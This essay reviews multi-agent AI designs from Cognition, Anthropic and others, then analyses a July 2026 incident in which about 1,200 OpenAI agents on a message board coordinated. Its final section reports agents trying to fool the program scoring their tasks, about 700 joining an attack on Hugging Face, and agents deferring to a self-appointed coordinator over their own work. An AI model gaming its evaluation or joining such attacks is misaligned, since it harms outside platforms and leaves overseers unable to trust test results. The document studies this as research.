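In June 2025 Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an argument against multi-agent systems. *Context Engineering* (2025) sets out his two principles. The first is that agents should share the full record of their work, not just individual messages. The second is that every action contains unstated decisions, and when agents act separately, these can conflict and produce bad results.

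In Yan's example, separate agents build the parts of a copy of the game Flappy Bird. Each agent can follow its instructions, but the parts may still not fit together. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone.

Yan's first principle is probably the best argument for high bandwidth from people who build such systems. A short instruction to copy Flappy Bird leaves open many choices about how things look and move. Nobody can announce all of these choices in advance, but a full record of the agents' work may reveal the ones nobody thought to mention. Agents that all followed a short broadcast plan could therefore still produce incompatible work.

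The second principle is more about selection, because agents that know about a conflict still have to settle it. Cognition's solution in 2025 was a single agent that has all the context and makes all the decisions. This avoids both problems, so it can't show which one mattered more.

That same month, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent plans a search, gives parts of it to other agents and combines what they find. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, each of the other agents works in its own context and returns a summary of about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Five 2,000-token summaries would fill only a twentieth of the lead agent's 200,000-token context. The lead agent also saves its plan outside its context in case the context overflows.

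Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that its group of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent on an internal test. For example, when asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the group found them by dividing up the work, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

Much of this gain may have come from extra computation. On a separate test of finding obscure information, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* reports that the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. When Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same budget, the teams did slightly worse on average. Anthropic's result therefore shows that a group can use a large budget well, but it does not show that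 organisation alone produced the gain.

The two companies disagreed less than they seemed to. As LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* points out, groups that mainly read are easier to build than groups that mainly write. Two agents can read the same web page without conflict, but if both edit the same program, they can make incompatible changes. In Anthropic's system, the other agents search and the lead agent puts the answer together.

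By April 2026, Cognition had added some multi-agent features to Devin. According to gu-log's summary, its new rule is that only one agent at a time changes the code while others contribute ideas. But Cursor's hundreds of workers all change code, so a group can build one program without this rule if it has other ways to settle conflicts.

One of Cognition's new agents reviews code that another agent wrote. ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production* reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per set of proposed changes, and that 58 percent of these bugs are severe. The reviewer starts with a clean context, so it can evidently do useful work without the full record that Yan recommended in 2025. Cognition still finds it hard to train models to delegate and communicate with one another.

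More bandwidth can also hinder a group of agents. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, a developer describes asking an orchestrator to check on agents that were still working. Its tool copied one agent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the orchestrator's context, when a short summary would have been enough. This is one anecdote, but it fits the finding that adding peer links to an orchestrated team increased discussion without significantly improving success.

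### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

OpenAI started the 1,200 agents as separate runs of a test and never gave them a joint task. About 95 percent were instances of the same research model. Many had impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in fooling the program they thought would score their work. Between 8 and 13 July 2026, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

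The agents had no official leader, and for the first few days they pursued several lines of work side by side. One agent took over another's notes on a shared task and appointed itself coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10 percent of the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

On 11 July most of the active agents joined a single attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 20 percent were taking part when one agent made a breakthrough. After another agent reproduced the result and posted it, participation rose to more than 90 percent. About 700 agents joined in all.

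About 500 agents never joined the attack, but most of them probably weren't on the board at the time. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined, so at most 53 stayed out. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious, and a small fraction kept working on their own tasks. Participation rates could be lower among randomly chosen instances, since OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and the investigators studied only those that used the board.

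Most agents don't seem to have joined because a coordinator told them to. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. A direct assignment or division of labour played a part in only 25 of these decisions, while interest in the scoring program played a part in 97. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these classifications carefully, and they warn that the AI analysis may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

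If the classifications are roughly right, most agents saw the same news and separately reached the same conclusion. The group then settled on one general plan without a vote or any single agent choosing it. Similar training probably helped. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone, and two of them independently invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other. The result fits the finding of Orogat and colleagues that agents agreed on a value when every agent could see everything.

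Many agents gave up work they had already started, which the workers in the false-statement experiments never had to do. Some agreed to run experiments that would help the others, at the risk of failing their own tasks. One wrote in its reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

The agents were much less unified in carrying out the details. They developed rules such as HOLD, for telling others to wait, and VETO, for blocking a proposal. One agent asked the group for permission to email an outside researcher and dropped the idea after another vetoed it. But a different agent gave the group only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead, and others duplicated work or overwrote shared files despite a HOLD. The group was thus partly unified, with one general aim but no reliable way to settle every conflict.

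The channel also had high bandwidth. Agents divided files into more than a million fragments to post them, so the effect of bandwidth can't be separated in this case from that of a shared board or similar training. The investigators could not query the research model. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that the investigators apparently couldn't run experiments that removed one factor at a time.

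Something close to such a removal happened by accident early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply, but so many ordinary members also stopped that the drop doesn't show how much the group had depended on its coordinators. By the next day, another agent was coordinating some of the remaining agents and had introduced digital signatures so that they could tell whose instructions were genuine.
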